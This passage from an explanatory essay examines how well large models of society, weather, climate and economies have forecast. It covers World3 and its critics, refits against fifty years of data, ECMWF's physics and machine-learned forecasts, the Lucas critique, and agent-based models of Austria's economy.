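Narrowing a question further doesn't always make the answer easier to predict. Some of the outcomes were scales that combined several answers, such as a measure of material hardship based on 11 questions about hunger, eviction, unpaid bills and similar problems. The scales had a median *R*² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the other outcomes, probably because combining answers cancels out some of their random variation. Predicting overall hardship is also likely to be more useful to someone planning support for poor families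 than predicting whether they will miss one particular bill.

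## Simulating a whole society

The engineer Jay Forrester, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began by modelling companies. He explained waves of hiring and layoffs as overshoot, in which managers react too late or too strongly to changes in sales. In 1970 he attended a meeting of the Club of Rome, an informal group seeking new approaches to social and environmental problems, and on the flight home he sketched a model of the whole world, later called World2. A team led by his former student Dennis Meadows then built a larger model, World3, for the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972). World3 simulates population, industry, food, resources and pollution worldwide from 1900 to 2100, whereas the Fragile Families researchers tried to predict single outcomes for individual families.

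### Stocks, flows and lookup tables

World3 consists of stocks, such as people, factories and unmined ore, and of flows that fill or drain them. The computer updates each stock by simple bookkeeping:

new level = old level + time step × (inflow − outflow).

Births add to the population and deaths subtract from it. Nonrenewable resources have no inflow, so they can only fall. Brian Hayes translated the program line by line for "Computation and the Human Predicament" (*American Scientist*, 2012) and counted about 150 equations, of which only 12 are for stocks and 21 for flows. The rest determine how fast the flows should run, given the state of everything else. The model also contains more than 400 constants, starting values and table entries, which have to come from knowledge of the real world.

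Many of these numbers belong to lookup tables, which list the value of one variable for several values of another. One table gives the resources each person uses at different levels of industrial output. In 1970 the world average was about $230 of industrial output per person, and the team set resource use at that level to 1. Americans had about $1,600 of output each and used about seven times as many resources as the world average. The table's curve then levels off, because richer people spend more of their extra income on services. Data on steel and copper consumption supported this shape.

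Another table, for the effect of pollution on life expectancy, was largely a guess. The team had hardly any global data, but argued that leaving pollution out would be a bigger mistake than guessing. They assumed that ten times the 1970 level of pollution would have almost no effect and a hundred times would have a large one. They tried several curves, found that the model's general behaviour barely changed, and kept a cautious one.

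The modellers also had to decide how to combine effects. In World3, food, health services, pollution and crowding all influence life expectancy. The model multiplies the four effects and keeps the result between 20 and 80 years. Hayes points out that adding them would have been just as natural and could give very different results. If health services disappeared, adding the effects would remove only the contribution from health services, while multiplying them without the limits could reduce life expectancy to zero.

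### One loop, step by step

Invented numbers can illustrate the loop that drives industrial growth. Suppose that each year capital (factories and machines) produces output worth half its value, a fifth of that output becomes new capital, and 5 percent of the old capital wears out.

| Year | Capital at start | Output | New capital | Worn out | Capital at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 10 | 5 | 105 |
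| 2 | 105 | 52.5 | 10.5 | 5.25 | 110.25 |
| 3 | 110.25 | 55.1 | 11.0 | 5.5 | 115.8 |

Capital grows by 5 percent a year and doubles in about 14 years.

Now add resources. As the best deposits run out, industry needs more of its capital to extract the same amount of ore and oil. If extraction takes a share *f* of all capital, only the rest produces output, and the yearly growth rate of capital becomes

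0.5 × 0.2 × (1 − *f*) − 0.05 = 0.05 − 0.1*f*.

Growth stops when *f* reaches one half. If capital is 200 when *f* reaches 0.6, output is 40 and new capital is 8. But 10 units wear out, so capital falls to 198. Industry keeps using up resources as it shrinks, which raises *f* and speeds up the decline.

This is roughly what happens in World3's "standard run", also called business as usual, which assumes no major change in how the world works. About 95 percent of the resources remain in 1970, but growing industry then uses them quickly. When investment can no longer keep up with wear, industry declines. Agriculture and health services decline too, because they depend on industry for products such as fertilizer and hospital equipment. Population keeps rising for a while before lack of food and health care pushes up the death rate.

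### How delays cause overshoot

A growing system can pass a limit before anyone notices if the consequences take time to appear. World3 includes several such delays. A newborn takes about 15 years to reach childbearing age, and some carcinogens take as long as 20 years to make people ill.

World industrial output was growing by 7 percent a year in the mid-1960s, fast enough to double every ten years. Suppose industry releases one unit this year of a poison that takes 20 years to cause illness, and emissions grow with output. By the time that unit causes illness, industry will be releasing four units a year. Even if governments then stop all emissions, illness will keep rising for another 20 years, because the poison released in the meantime has yet to take effect. Without growth, the same delay would matter much less, because the emissions causing illness at any time would be as large as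 current emissions.

The result of an overshoot depends on whether it damages what the system relies on. Fish stocks may recover if boats stay in port for a few years, and the catch can then settle or swing up and down. Burnt oil doesn't come back, and eroded farmland recovers very slowly, so World3's overshoots usually end in collapse.

### "Measurement without data"

The economist William Nordhaus attacked World2 in a 1973 paper with "measurement without data" in its title. World2 had 43 variables connected by 22 nonlinear relationships and several linear ones, and his main objection was that not one came "from actual data or empirical studies". *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (Resilience, 2018), by the chemist Ugo Bardi, a defender of world models, quotes this objection.

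He also tested parts of the model separately. For the population sector, he took the equation linking births to material living standards, held food, pollution and crowding constant, and found that the resulting curve didn't match figures from several countries. In *The debate on World dynamics*, Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) replied that the comparison was unfair because food, pollution and crowding had not stayed constant in the real countries, so the data showed the combined effect of all of them. When Forrester ran the complete model, its birth rates changed with income roughly as they did in the data.

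A hypothetical example shows why he had a point. Suppose a rise in income, with everything else fixed, adds 2 births per thousand people, but usually comes with other changes that reduce births by 5 per thousand. The data will show 3 fewer births per thousand as income rises, even though the effect of income alone is positive. Testing one equation from a whole-system model against raw data can therefore lead someone to reject a correct equation.

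But the reply doesn't resolve Nordhaus's objection, because many other pairs of effects, such as +4 and −7, also add up to −3. A modeller who checks only the combined result can't tell which pair is right, and the pairs will give different forecasts once the two effects stop moving together. Choosing between them requires measuring each effect separately, as Nordhaus asked.

Bardi compares Forrester with Newton, who proposed a law of gravity and then checked it against the planets. The comparison is too generous, because Newton's law has a single constant to adjust and has passed very precise tests, while a world model has many constants and only one history to compare them with. But "without data" was an exaggeration as a description of world modelling in general. In a 1992 paper that Bardi quotes, Nordhaus himself accepted that Meadows's team seemed to have calibrated some of World3's equations,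 such as the one for population, to available data.

Nordhaus also doubted that anyone could make serious economic predictions 130 years ahead (reprinted in MacroBusiness' *Dr Keen*, 2020). Bardi notes that Nordhaus later built a long-range model himself, the climate-economy model DICE. Nordhaus's example was World2's prediction that the world's material standard of living would peak in 1990 and then decline. Average income has risen a great deal since then, so the peak did not come in 1990. Forrester's defenders can answer that he was interested in the general pattern, not the dates. They would then need to say how late the peak could come before they counted the model as wrong.

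### World3 and fifty years of data

Researchers have since compared World3 with what actually happened, mostly using four scenarios:

| Scenario | Assumption | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual (BAU) | Historical patterns continue | Collapse from lack of resources |
| Business as usual 2 (BAU2) | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution |
| Comprehensive technology (CT) | Very rapid technological improvement | Growth ends, followed by a moderate decline |
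| Stabilized world (SW) | New social priorities as well as technology | No collapse, and welfare stays high |

Gaya Herrington compared these four scenarios with data on ten variables, including population, food, pollution and human welfare. She wrote a master's thesis on this under her earlier name (Branderhorst, 2020, in *Update to Limits to Growth*) and published the work in 2021 (Herrington, in *Update to limits to growth*). BAU2 and CT fitted best and SW worst, although all four were fairly close to the data. In the thesis she called this agreement "a testament to the accuracy of World3".

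That is hard to accept, because the four scenarios lead to very different futures, and if the data agree with all of them, we can't yet use the data to choose between them. For several variables, the scenarios diverge significantly only after 2020, and Herrington herself warned that a few more years of data could reverse the ranking. Earlier comparisons by Graham Turner, who supervised the thesis, had ranked BAU first. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) also ranked BAU first, with an average error of 0.332, compared with 0.347 for BAU2.

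Which scenario fits best depends partly on which data researchers use. Nobody knows the Earth's total supply of nonrenewable resources, so Nebel and colleagues used fossil fuel consumption as a substitute. For pollution, which in World3 means long-lived substances such as lead, mercury and some pesticides, they used the concentration of carbon dioxide. *Understanding Global Systems Today* (Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues, 2015) had already pointed out that available data make it hard to test the model's assumptions about these two quantities, which cause the collapses in BAU and BAU2.

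The comparisons also mainly used a version of World3 from the team's 30-year update, so the data from before that update are not strictly out-of-sample, though Hayes describes the changes to the model over the years as subtle. Nebel and colleagues give no error for a simple baseline, such as a continuing trend. The model follows world population very closely, but population changes so smoothly that a continuing trend would probably have done well too.

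The original model offers a cleaner test. In the reference run that the team published in its 1974 technical report, world population reaches 6 billion in 2000, close to the true figure of about 6.1 billion, and peaks at 7 billion in 2030. The real population passed 8 billion in 2022, so the model's peak was more than 1 billion too low, even though the model had been nearly exact after a quarter of a century.

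### Fitting 35 parameters to eight series

Nebel and colleagues also refitted the model. They chose 35 parameters that the computer could change and eight data series to match: population, industrial output, food, pollution, resources, services, human welfare and ecological footprint. Starting from BAU2, the computer varied one parameter at a time between 50% and 150% of its value. It kept the change that lowered the overall error most, then repeated the process.

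The error fell to 0.272, 18 percent below BAU's. The fit improved for industrial output, pollution and services, but got worse for food, resources and human welfare. The refitted model still shows a collapse caused by resource shortages, and Nebel and colleagues put the collapse between 2024 and 2030.

Some of the new parameter values are implausible. The delay before persistent pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116, and the share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75 percent to 102 percent, which is impossible. A correct calculation can produce such a value when it searches only for a small error, because an impossible value in one place can compensate for something wrong elsewhere in the model.

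Different starting values also led to different sets of parameters with similar errors. The capital loop shows how this can happen. Suppose industry reinvests 30 percent of output instead of 20 percent, and 10 percent of capital wears out each year instead of 5 percent. Capital still grows by 5 percent a year, since 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.05, so no amount of data on total capital during the growth phase can distinguish the two versions. They behave differently once resources become scarce:

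| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output reinvested | 20% | 30% |
| Capital worn out each year | 5% | 10% |
| Growth while extraction needs no capital | 5% | 5% |
| Share of capital in extraction at which growth stops | one half | one third |
| Growth when extraction takes 60% of capital | −1% | −4% |

More years of the same data wouldn't help, but a survey of how long machines last would settle the matter quickly.

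Fifty years of eight series give about 400 observations, but each new year adds little information because a smooth exponential curve has only a level and a growth rate. For five of the series, the units differed, so Nebel and colleagues compared only yearly rates of change, not levels. They are reassured that every version they tried ended in overshoot and collapse. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one particular set of numbers, but it can't show that the equations are right, because all the versions shared them.

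### Why growth doesn't reveal the turning point

Meadows's team assumed that in 1970 the world had enough resources to last 250 years at 1970 rates of use. If use grows by 4 percent a year, the total consumed after *t* years, measured in years of 1970 use, is

(e^(0.04*t*) − 1) ÷ 0.04.

Suppose use of a resource grows 4% a year from 1970, and extraction becomes expensive only when half the stock is gone. If the stock equals 250 years of use at the 1970 rate, that happens after ln(1 + 0.04 × 125) ÷ 0.04, or about 45 years, in 2015. If the stock is twice as large, it happens after about 60 years, in 2030. Until 2015, both stocks would produce the same figures for industry, food and population. A modeller in 2014 could therefore have assumed the wrong stock, fitted the data perfectly, and been 15 years wrong about when extraction would become expensive. If people find new deposits or substitutes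 quickly enough, that might never happen.

Meadows's team wrote that World3 is valid only until growth ends, because people would change their behaviour in a collapse and nobody knows how. Nebel and colleagues likewise consider the model's connections valid only while the curves are rising, and advise against relying on the timing of the peak. Yet Meadows's team also wrote that, without major changes, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". This forecast is conditional, and the team's confidence in it comes from the limits they assumed, not from how well the model fits the twentieth century.

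The next ten years should be more informative than the last fifty. If the refitted model is right, mining and energy should take a growing share of the world's investment, and industrial output per person should then fall and stay down. Food per person should fall next, and then death rates should rise. A forecaster could test this by predicting, for example, that industrial output per person in 2035 will be at least 20 percent below its earlier peak. Extrapolating simple trends would miss such a fall, so a correct prediction would be real evidence for the model. If output per person is at a record high in 2035 and extraction costs have not risen, that would rule out a resource collapse on the refitted timetable.

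Other changes would be weaker evidence. World population could fall because people choose to have fewer children, without any shortage. Nebel and colleagues point to a decline in human welfare from 2019 and a higher death rate in 2020, but the COVID-19 pandemic could explain most of that, and they acknowledge that World3 can't reproduce such short-term events.

### FuturICT and the difference between "when" and "if"

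Later plans for simulating society promised less about the distant future. *FuturICT* (Helbing, 2011) proposed combining many models of the economy, technology, society and the environment in a "Living Earth Simulator" and supplying them with data from a worldwide network of sensors. The project was competing for up to €1 billion over ten years from the European Commission and national funders, but Helbing wrote that long-term forecasts were not one of its goals. He thought they were possible only for a few global trends, such as population growth, and that exact timing was generally hard to predict in social systems.

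He distinguished a forecast, which specifies when something will happen, from a predictive model, which specifies the conditions under which it is likely to happen. One of his examples is the blackout of 4 November 2006, which began when a German operator switched off a power line so that a ship could pass. This started a chain reaction that cut off electricity in large parts of Europe, because the earlier safety analysis had not considered that another line might fail at the same time. A model showing that the grid could not survive both events would have been valuable even though it could not have predicted the date.

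Helbing also argued that short forecasts are often enough. Traffic lights that measure the cars entering a road, as well as those leaving it, can predict when the next group of vehicles will arrive and turn green at that moment, without a forecast of that evening's traffic.

FuturICT would not have simulated every person. Helbing expected collective behaviour to be simpler than individual behaviour, because norms, laws and imitation make people act alike. This assumption may hold for commuter traffic but not for a revolution. In 2013 the European Commission chose two other projects, so nobody built or tested the full system.

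### Populations of language models

Researchers can now build simulated societies out of large language models. Each model receives a description of a person, such as their age, job and opinions, and produces what that person might say or do. The program passes the results on to other simulated people, who respond. Older agent-based models require someone to write a rule for every kind of decision. A language model can respond to situations that the designer never thought of, but its assumptions are much harder to see than those in written rules.

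A simulation of a whole society has to pass several tests. The simplest is whether the simulated people give the same answers as the real individuals they represent. A simulation can fail this test and still get the average answer right, because individual errors may cancel out. It can also get both the individual and average answers right but become inaccurate once the simulated people begin to influence one another.

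A large simulated population does not guarantee an accurate average. Suppose half of all real people would accept a vaccine, but the language model makes each simulated person accept it with a probability of 60 percent. In a population of 1,000, 600 will accept, give or take about 15. Adding another million people will make the result more precise but leave it 10 percentage points too high, because every simulated person has the same bias.

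The Dutch fertility study gives little reason to expect language models to be unusually good at predicting individuals, and collective outcomes may be even harder to predict. Luck matters so much in Twitter cascades that even a simulation with a perfect copy of every user's habits might not predict which post would spread, although it could estimate well how often large cascades occur.

As with pretrained forecasting models, the training data may already include the result of an old survey or election. The safest test is therefore to record the simulation's predictions before the event and check whether they are closer to the outcome than the previous survey's result.

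### What a simulation can establish without forecasting

A model that forecasts badly can still show that its assumptions have a consequence nobody expected. Meadows's team did this by removing World3's limits one at a time. With twice the resources, pollution ended growth. When the team also assumed recycling and cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter, farmland ran out. Doubling crop yields then allowed industry to grow so much that pollution returned. Replacing the higher yields with perfect birth control delayed the food crisis by about 20 years. With all these measures, growth still ended before 2100, in three simultaneous crises.

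Someone who studied only resources, or only pollution, would have missed this pattern. But the pattern doesn't prove that technology can't prevent a collapse, because it depends heavily on whether technology improves once or keeps improving. The fourfold cut in pollution happens once, in 1975. If output grows by 7 percent a year, it quadruples in about 20 years and cancels the entire gain. If pollution per unit of output also fell by 7 percent every year, total pollution would stay almost constant.

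Simulations can also reveal assumptions like this one, and a smaller model often makes them easier to find. *Understanding World Models*, an early paper on comparing such models, recommends building simple, transparent models to check parts of a complex one. The capital loop above, for example, reproduces the downturn of the standard run with four numbers, so anyone who doubts the downturn knows which numbers to question first.

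In the 1970s, Forrester used his world model to recommend to a congressional committee that governments slow population growth by limiting investment in industry and food production, according to American Scientist. If the model was wrong, this policy would have caused needless hunger. Allen (1975), in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a critique published by the research organisation RAND, concluded that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated the case for their model.

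Meadows's team expected technological improvement to slow down because pollution becomes more expensive to remove as more of it is removed. At one sugar-processing plant, removing all the organic waste from the water would have cost 100 times as much as removing 30 percent of it. If costs rise as steeply in most industries, pollution per unit of output cannot keep falling by 7 percent a year for long, though it might if engineers keep finding cheaper processes. Researchers can investigate this one industry at a time, which would test World3's conclusion better than another comparison of its growth curves with the past.

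## Why weather models improved and economic models struggled

Weather forecasting is the strongest counterexample to the idea that forecasters of a complex system should stick to a few variables. The main weather centres compute wind, pressure, temperature and humidity together for the whole globe, and their forecasts have improved for more than 40 years. Economists also began building large models in the mid-twentieth century, with much less success.

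### One cycle of a weather forecast

Around 1900, the meteorologists Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed using the laws of motion and heat to calculate tomorrow's weather from today's. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) describes how forecasters now do this. A computer divides the atmosphere into boxes, uses current conditions to calculate how each box will change over the next few minutes, updates them all and repeats. In 2015 the most detailed model at ECMWF, the European weather centre, had two million columns of boxes and took 1,440 ten-minute steps to forecast ten days ahead. Some processes, such as the updraughts inside a cloud, are smaller than a box, so the model uses formulas for their average effect.

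The model needs a starting state, and no instrument can measure the whole atmosphere. Forecasters therefore begin with a first guess, which is the previous forecast for the present moment, and correct it with about ten million observations a day, mostly from satellites. Suppose the first guess for one town is 10°C, with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer there reads 12°C, with a typical error of half a degree. The best estimate *x* minimizes

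(*x* − 10)² ÷ 1² + (*x* − 12)² ÷ 0.5².

The answer is 11.6°C, closer to the thermometer reading because the thermometer is more reliable. ECMWF has used a much larger version of this calculation, called 4D-Var, since 1997. It searches for a starting state that is close to the first guess and that, when the model is run forward from it for several hours, also gives a close match to all the observations in that period. An afternoon measurement can therefore correct the morning's estimate for a place upwind that has no instruments.

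Some error always remains, and it grows as the forecast runs. Forecasters therefore run an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, usually with small random changes to the model too. If it rains in a town in 35 of 50 runs, the chance of rain there is about 70 percent. Users can be more confident in the forecast when the runs stay close together.

Within days, forecasters can compare a forecast with the actual weather, and the latest forecast becomes the first guess for the next cycle. They can also trace an error to its source. A six-day forecast for 15 February 2014 was badly wrong over Europe, and forecasters followed the error back along the path of an atmospheric wave to the tropical East Pacific, where wind measurements were sparse. When they reran the forecast and kept that region close to its observed state, the error over Europe fell by about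 half. Forecasters could not have traced the error to the Pacific with a model of Europe alone, even if they only wanted to predict European weather.

### What forecasters gained

Bauer and colleagues report that forecasts three to ten days ahead gained about one day of lead time per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. When ECMWF was established, useful forecasts ten days ahead were "little more than a dream", according to the World Meteorological Organization's history *Weather and Climate Forecasting*. The centre reached that goal in February 2010.

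Progress is slow because forecast errors grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, halving the error in the starting state extends the forecast by only two days. To gain one day per decade, forecasters would have to cut the starting error by about 29 percent every decade, even with a perfect model.

Part of the gain could come from weather that was easier to predict, so ECMWF also scores a persistence baseline, which assumes that the weather stays the same. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that the yearly average error of six-day forecasts had fallen to its lowest level in both hemispheres. The baseline's error had also fallen in the southern hemisphere, so less changeable weather probably helped there, but it had risen in the northern hemisphere, where forecasts improved despite more changeable weather.

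The centre scores each new version of its model in the same way. An upgrade in November 2024 improved probability forecasts of near-surface temperatures in the northern winter by 11 percent one day ahead and 2 percent ten days ahead. Results in the tropics were mixed, and some ensemble runs began to produce rather extreme weather. Haiden and colleagues expect a later version to reduce the spread. Few people who model societies find out this quickly when a change to their model has made something worse.

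Detailed weather forecasts still have a limited lead time. Bauer and colleagues put the limit at hours to days for small-scale events, one to two weeks for dangerous weather, about a month for large-scale patterns, and about a season for global anomalies. At long lead times, forecasters have to average over larger areas and longer periods to find anything predictable, as in the coarse-graining of cellular automata.

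### Learned weather models

In 2025 ECMWF began running AIFS, a neural network trained on past weather, alongside its physics model. AIFS takes the recent state of the global atmosphere, predicts the state six hours later, and uses that prediction as the input for the next step. Like the physics model, it predicts many variables together, but it doesn't solve the equations of motion.

Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that AIFS typically reduced errors in forecasts several days ahead by 5 to 15 percent compared with the physics model. For rain and snow, the improvement was about 10 percent, equivalent to half a day to a day of lead time, or five to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Deciding whether to evacuate a coast requires forecasts of both a tropical cyclone's position and its intensity. AIFS predicted position much better than the physics model, but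 it made cyclones too weak, so its intensity errors were generally larger.

Physical knowledge still helps machine-learned weather forecasting. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that precipitation forecasts improved substantially after the developers added limits that keep the network's output physically consistent, for example by ruling out negative rainfall.

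AIFS also depends on the older, physics-based system. According to ECMWF, the second version of the AIFS ensemble was trained mainly on data for 1979 to 2022 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model. AIFS starts its forecasts from the physics system's estimate of the current atmosphere, so ECMWF (2026) told users that upgrading the physics model will very probably require upgrading AIFS. Researchers at the centre are trying to remove this dependence. *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) describes progress on a model that forecasts directly from observations and has already produced forecasts several days ahead.

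Learned models are evidence that forecasters don't need to write down a system's equations, but they don't support the case for narrow models. AIFS still covers the whole atmosphere, and it learned from more than 40 years of detailed global records.

### Climate projections

Climate projections estimate averages, not the weather on a particular day in 2060, which nobody can forecast. These averages depend much more on future emissions than on the starting state. If carbon dioxide reduces the heat escaping to space, the planet has to warm until the outgoing heat again matches the incoming sunlight, whatever the weather was at the start.

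Modellers can't score such projections every day, but some are now old enough to check. In 2020, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, from models published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed. Ten matched it, and 14 did after the researchers accounted for differences between the assumed and actual changes in greenhouse gases and other influences on the planet's heat balance.

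The adjustment separates errors in the assumed heating from errors in the model's response to it. Suppose a model projects 0.9°C of warming from an extra 1.5 watts of heat per square metre, but the real world gets only 1 watt and warms by 0.6°C. The projected warming is 50 percent too high, but the model's warming per watt is correct. A 1988 projection by the climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues overestimated warming mostly because its middle scenario assumed larger increases in methane and some industrial gases than occurred.

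This is a better record than World3's, because extending the recent trend would have missed the warming. Global temperatures had hardly risen in the three decades before 1970. But the record covers only average global temperature, and a model can get that right and still be wrong about rainfall in a particular region.

### Economic models with hundreds of equations

The large economic models of the 1960s had separate equations for consumption, investment, wages, prices and much else. Economists fitted most of these equations to past data and then solved them together. A tiny version has one fitted equation, in which households spend a fixed amount *a* plus a share *b* of total income *Y*. Income is the sum of household spending, investment *I* and government spending *G*, so

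*Y* = (*a* + *I* + *G*) ÷ (1 − *b*).

If *b* is 0.6, an extra €1 billion of government spending raises income by €2.5 billion, because each person's spending becomes someone else's income. If *b* is really 0.7, the increase is €3.3 billion. An error of 0.1 in one equation therefore changes the size of the effect by about a third. A model with hundreds of equations has many such numbers, each estimated from a few decades of data at most.

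In 1972 the economist Charles Nelson compared one of the best of these models, built by researchers at the Federal Reserve, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania, with ARIMA equations that each forecast a single variable. The large model better fitted the data used to build it, but the simple equations were more accurate overall on later data.

Later models have not clearly solved the problem. Jensen (2019), in *The politics of physicists' social models*, writes that economic models with hundreds of variables predict growth little better than assuming next year's growth will equal this year's. Jaraiz (2026), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone*, compiles typical errors for growth forecasts one year ahead, which are about 1.3 percentage points for the International Monetary Fund's forecasts of advanced economies and about 1.0 for an average of many professional forecasters.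 Forecasts with errors of that size can fail to distinguish a good year from a stagnant one in an economy that normally grows by 2 percent a year.

### When a policy changes the behaviour behind an equation

Even a well-estimated equation can fail when a government uses it. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976, and it became known as the Lucas critique.

Suppose unemployment *u* depends on how far inflation *π* exceeds the inflation that people expected, *π*ᵉ:

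*u* = 5 − 0.5(*π* − *π*ᵉ).

Higher inflation than expected makes firms hire more, perhaps because their prices rise before the wages they have already agreed. For decades inflation varies around 2 percent, so people expect 2 percent. An economist who has data only on inflation and unemployment will find

*u* = 6 − 0.5*π*,

and the equation will fit very well. The government wants unemployment of 3 percent, so it raises inflation to 6 percent and keeps it there.

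| | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment the fitted equation predicts | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| First year | 6% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| After people adjust | 6% | 6% | 3% | 5% |

The policy works for a year. Then workers demand higher wages, unemployment returns to 5 percent, and the country still has higher inflation. A thousand more years of data from before the policy would not have helped, because people had always expected 2 percent inflation. In the 1970s, many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together, which simple equations of this kind had not predicted.

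The critique applies to both narrow and broad models. The fitted equation above has only two variables, and it fails because it leaves out a third. Hayek had similarly warned about relationships that hold only while everything else stays the same. The critique also mainly concerns projections of a new policy's effects. If the government had left inflation near 2 percent, the equation would have kept forecasting well.

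Lucas wanted economists to model what people are trying to achieve and how they form expectations, because he hoped these would change less than people's behaviour does. This led to the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models that central banks use today. They are more suitable for estimating what a policy would do, but their forecasts haven't been reliably better. Jaraiz cites research in which their forecasts for more than one quarter ahead were no more accurate than those of simple benchmarks.

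Christopher Sims took a different approach in *Macroeconomics and Reality* (1980). To estimate their equations, builders of large models had to decide in advance which variables did not affect which others, and Sims thought many of these decisions had no good justification. He proposed vector autoregression (VAR), in which each variable depends on the recent past of every variable in the model. With two variables and one period of history, the equations are

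*x*ₜ = *a* + *bx*ₜ₋₁ + *cy*ₜ₋₁ + noise

*y*ₜ = *d* + *ex*ₜ₋₁ + *fy*ₜ₋₁ + noise.

The data then determine whether *y* helps to predict *x*. But the number of coefficients grows with the square of the number of variables. Two variables need six coefficients, eight need 72 and a hundred need 10,100. A forecaster with 50 years of quarterly data has only 200 observations of each variable, so Sims's method, which allows feedback between variables, works best with only a few. A VAR also describes how the economy behaved under past policies, so the Lucas critique still applies if a government uses a VAR to choose a new policy.

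### A simulated Austria

An agent-based model simulates the individual people and firms whose decisions make up the economy. An early example dates from 1974, according to the review *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024), but for decades such models mostly reproduced general patterns, such as booms and crashes, without forecasting particular economies. The models also have so many possible rules and parameters that critics thought they could be made to match any data.

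Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, reduced that freedom by taking most parameters from official statistics. Their model of Austria has nearly nine million simulated people, one for each real person, and firms in 62 industries. Each quarter, firms and households forecast growth and inflation with a simple rule fitted to past data. Firms then decide how much to produce and what to charge, hire workers, buy materials and borrow from a bank. Consumers search for sellers, and some don't find what they want. The model adds up the transactions to get GDP.

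The team started the model in 39 different quarters between 2010 and 2019, ran it 500 times from each, and averaged the runs. The table shows the skill of its GDP forecasts against two baselines: a VAR with eight variables and an AR(1), which predicts GDP growth from the previous quarter's growth alone.

| Lead time | Agent-based model against VAR | Agent-based model against AR(1) | DSGE model against AR(1) |
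|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | −13.0% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 1 year | 25.6% | −5.5% | −8.2% |
| 2 years | 46.0% | −3.4% | −2.0% |
| 3 years | 49.2% | −2.7% | 3.7% |

The agent-based model, which simulates nine million people, did about as well as AR(1), a single equation with one variable. It beat the VAR by a wide margin at long lead times, but the VAR was a weak benchmark. The VAR's typical error three years ahead was 5.83 percent of GDP, compared with 2.89 percent for AR(1), probably because it had 72 coefficients to estimate from a sample that began with only 53 quarters.

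None of the differences in the table, including the 49 percent one, is statistically significant. Three-year forecasts that start one quarter apart cover mostly the same events, and the test period has room for only three that don't overlap. An earlier version of the paper, *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model* (Poledna, Miess and Hommes, 2020), claimed that the model could "significantly outperform" VAR and DSGE models in the long run. The 2023 version claims only that the model can compete with them, which the results support.

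The test was also easier than real forecasting. The team used final, revised data, and Austria's tables of what each industry buys from the others appear four to five years late. A forecaster in 2012 therefore could not have started the model from the true state of the economy that year.

In another test, Poledna and colleagues gave the models the actual future values of exports, imports and government consumption. The agent-based model's error three years ahead fell by more than half, from about 3.0 to 1.3 percent of GDP. Part of the improvement is arithmetic, since these quantities are components of GDP. But it also shows that the model is narrow in how it treats foreign trade. The model describes Austrian firms in great detail but predicts trade by extending past values, even though a small country's economy depends heavily on its neighbours.

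### Tests in other countries

A test on one country over one decade is not enough to judge a method. Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, ran Poledna's model for 38 countries from 20 starting quarters each. Its GDP errors were 3 to 12 percent larger than those of AR(1), depending on the lead time. It did even worse against AR(1) on household consumption, but its investment errors were about 30 percent smaller than AR(1)'s. The original finding of roughly equal accuracy on GDP therefore held up fairly well, though the large model was slightly less accurate.

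Wiese and colleagues also built their own model, with a housing market, more varied households and seven parameters fitted to data up to early 2013. Its GDP errors were 38 to 63 percent smaller than AR(1)'s. This is the best result so far for an economic simulation of this kind, but the scoring method may exaggerate it. The researchers scored individual random runs instead of the average of many runs, which favours models whose runs vary less. Suppose the outcome varies around the best possible forecast with a standard deviation of 1. A model whose runs vary around that forecast by the same amount will have a typical error of √2, or 1.41. A model that always gives that forecast will have an error of 1, which is 29 percent smaller, even though it has no better information about the future.

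Three of the seven parameters were switches for extra detail, such as firms' own forecasts of their growth. The fitting turned all three off in every country. This detail seems to have helped the model less than the parameters that control how much firms try to produce when workers or machines are scarce.

Jaraiz instead tested how small an agent-based model can be. His model has about 2,000 simulated workers and takes nearly all its data from a single table of trade between industries. For Austria from 2011 to 2019, its growth forecasts were off by an average of 1.22 percentage points. In the five years without a crisis, the average error was 0.42 points, about the same as for Austria's leading forecasters, but nobody knows in advance which years will be free of crises. For Germany, the forecasts were too high by an average of 3.7 points, more than the economy grows in most years. Jaraiz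 attributes this to Germany's dependence on exports and wants to link the national models.

A model that doesn't beat AR(1) can still be useful if it helps explain the result, because AR(1) gives only a number. Researchers used a version of Poledna's model to study inflation in Canada after the pandemic, according to *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models*. They attributed the inflation first to the cost of materials, then to expectations of further inflation, and finally to demand from other firms. A central bank might respond differently to each cause. But, as with the birth rates in Forrester's world model, matching total inflation would not prove that the model has the separate causes right.

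### Laws, measurements and scores

Weather and economic modelling differ more in how modellers can find and correct mistakes than in how many variables the models have. ECMWF's model has millions of boxes and the Austrian model has millions of people, but only ECMWF's clearly beats simple baselines, so the number of variables doesn't explain why weather models improved so much more.

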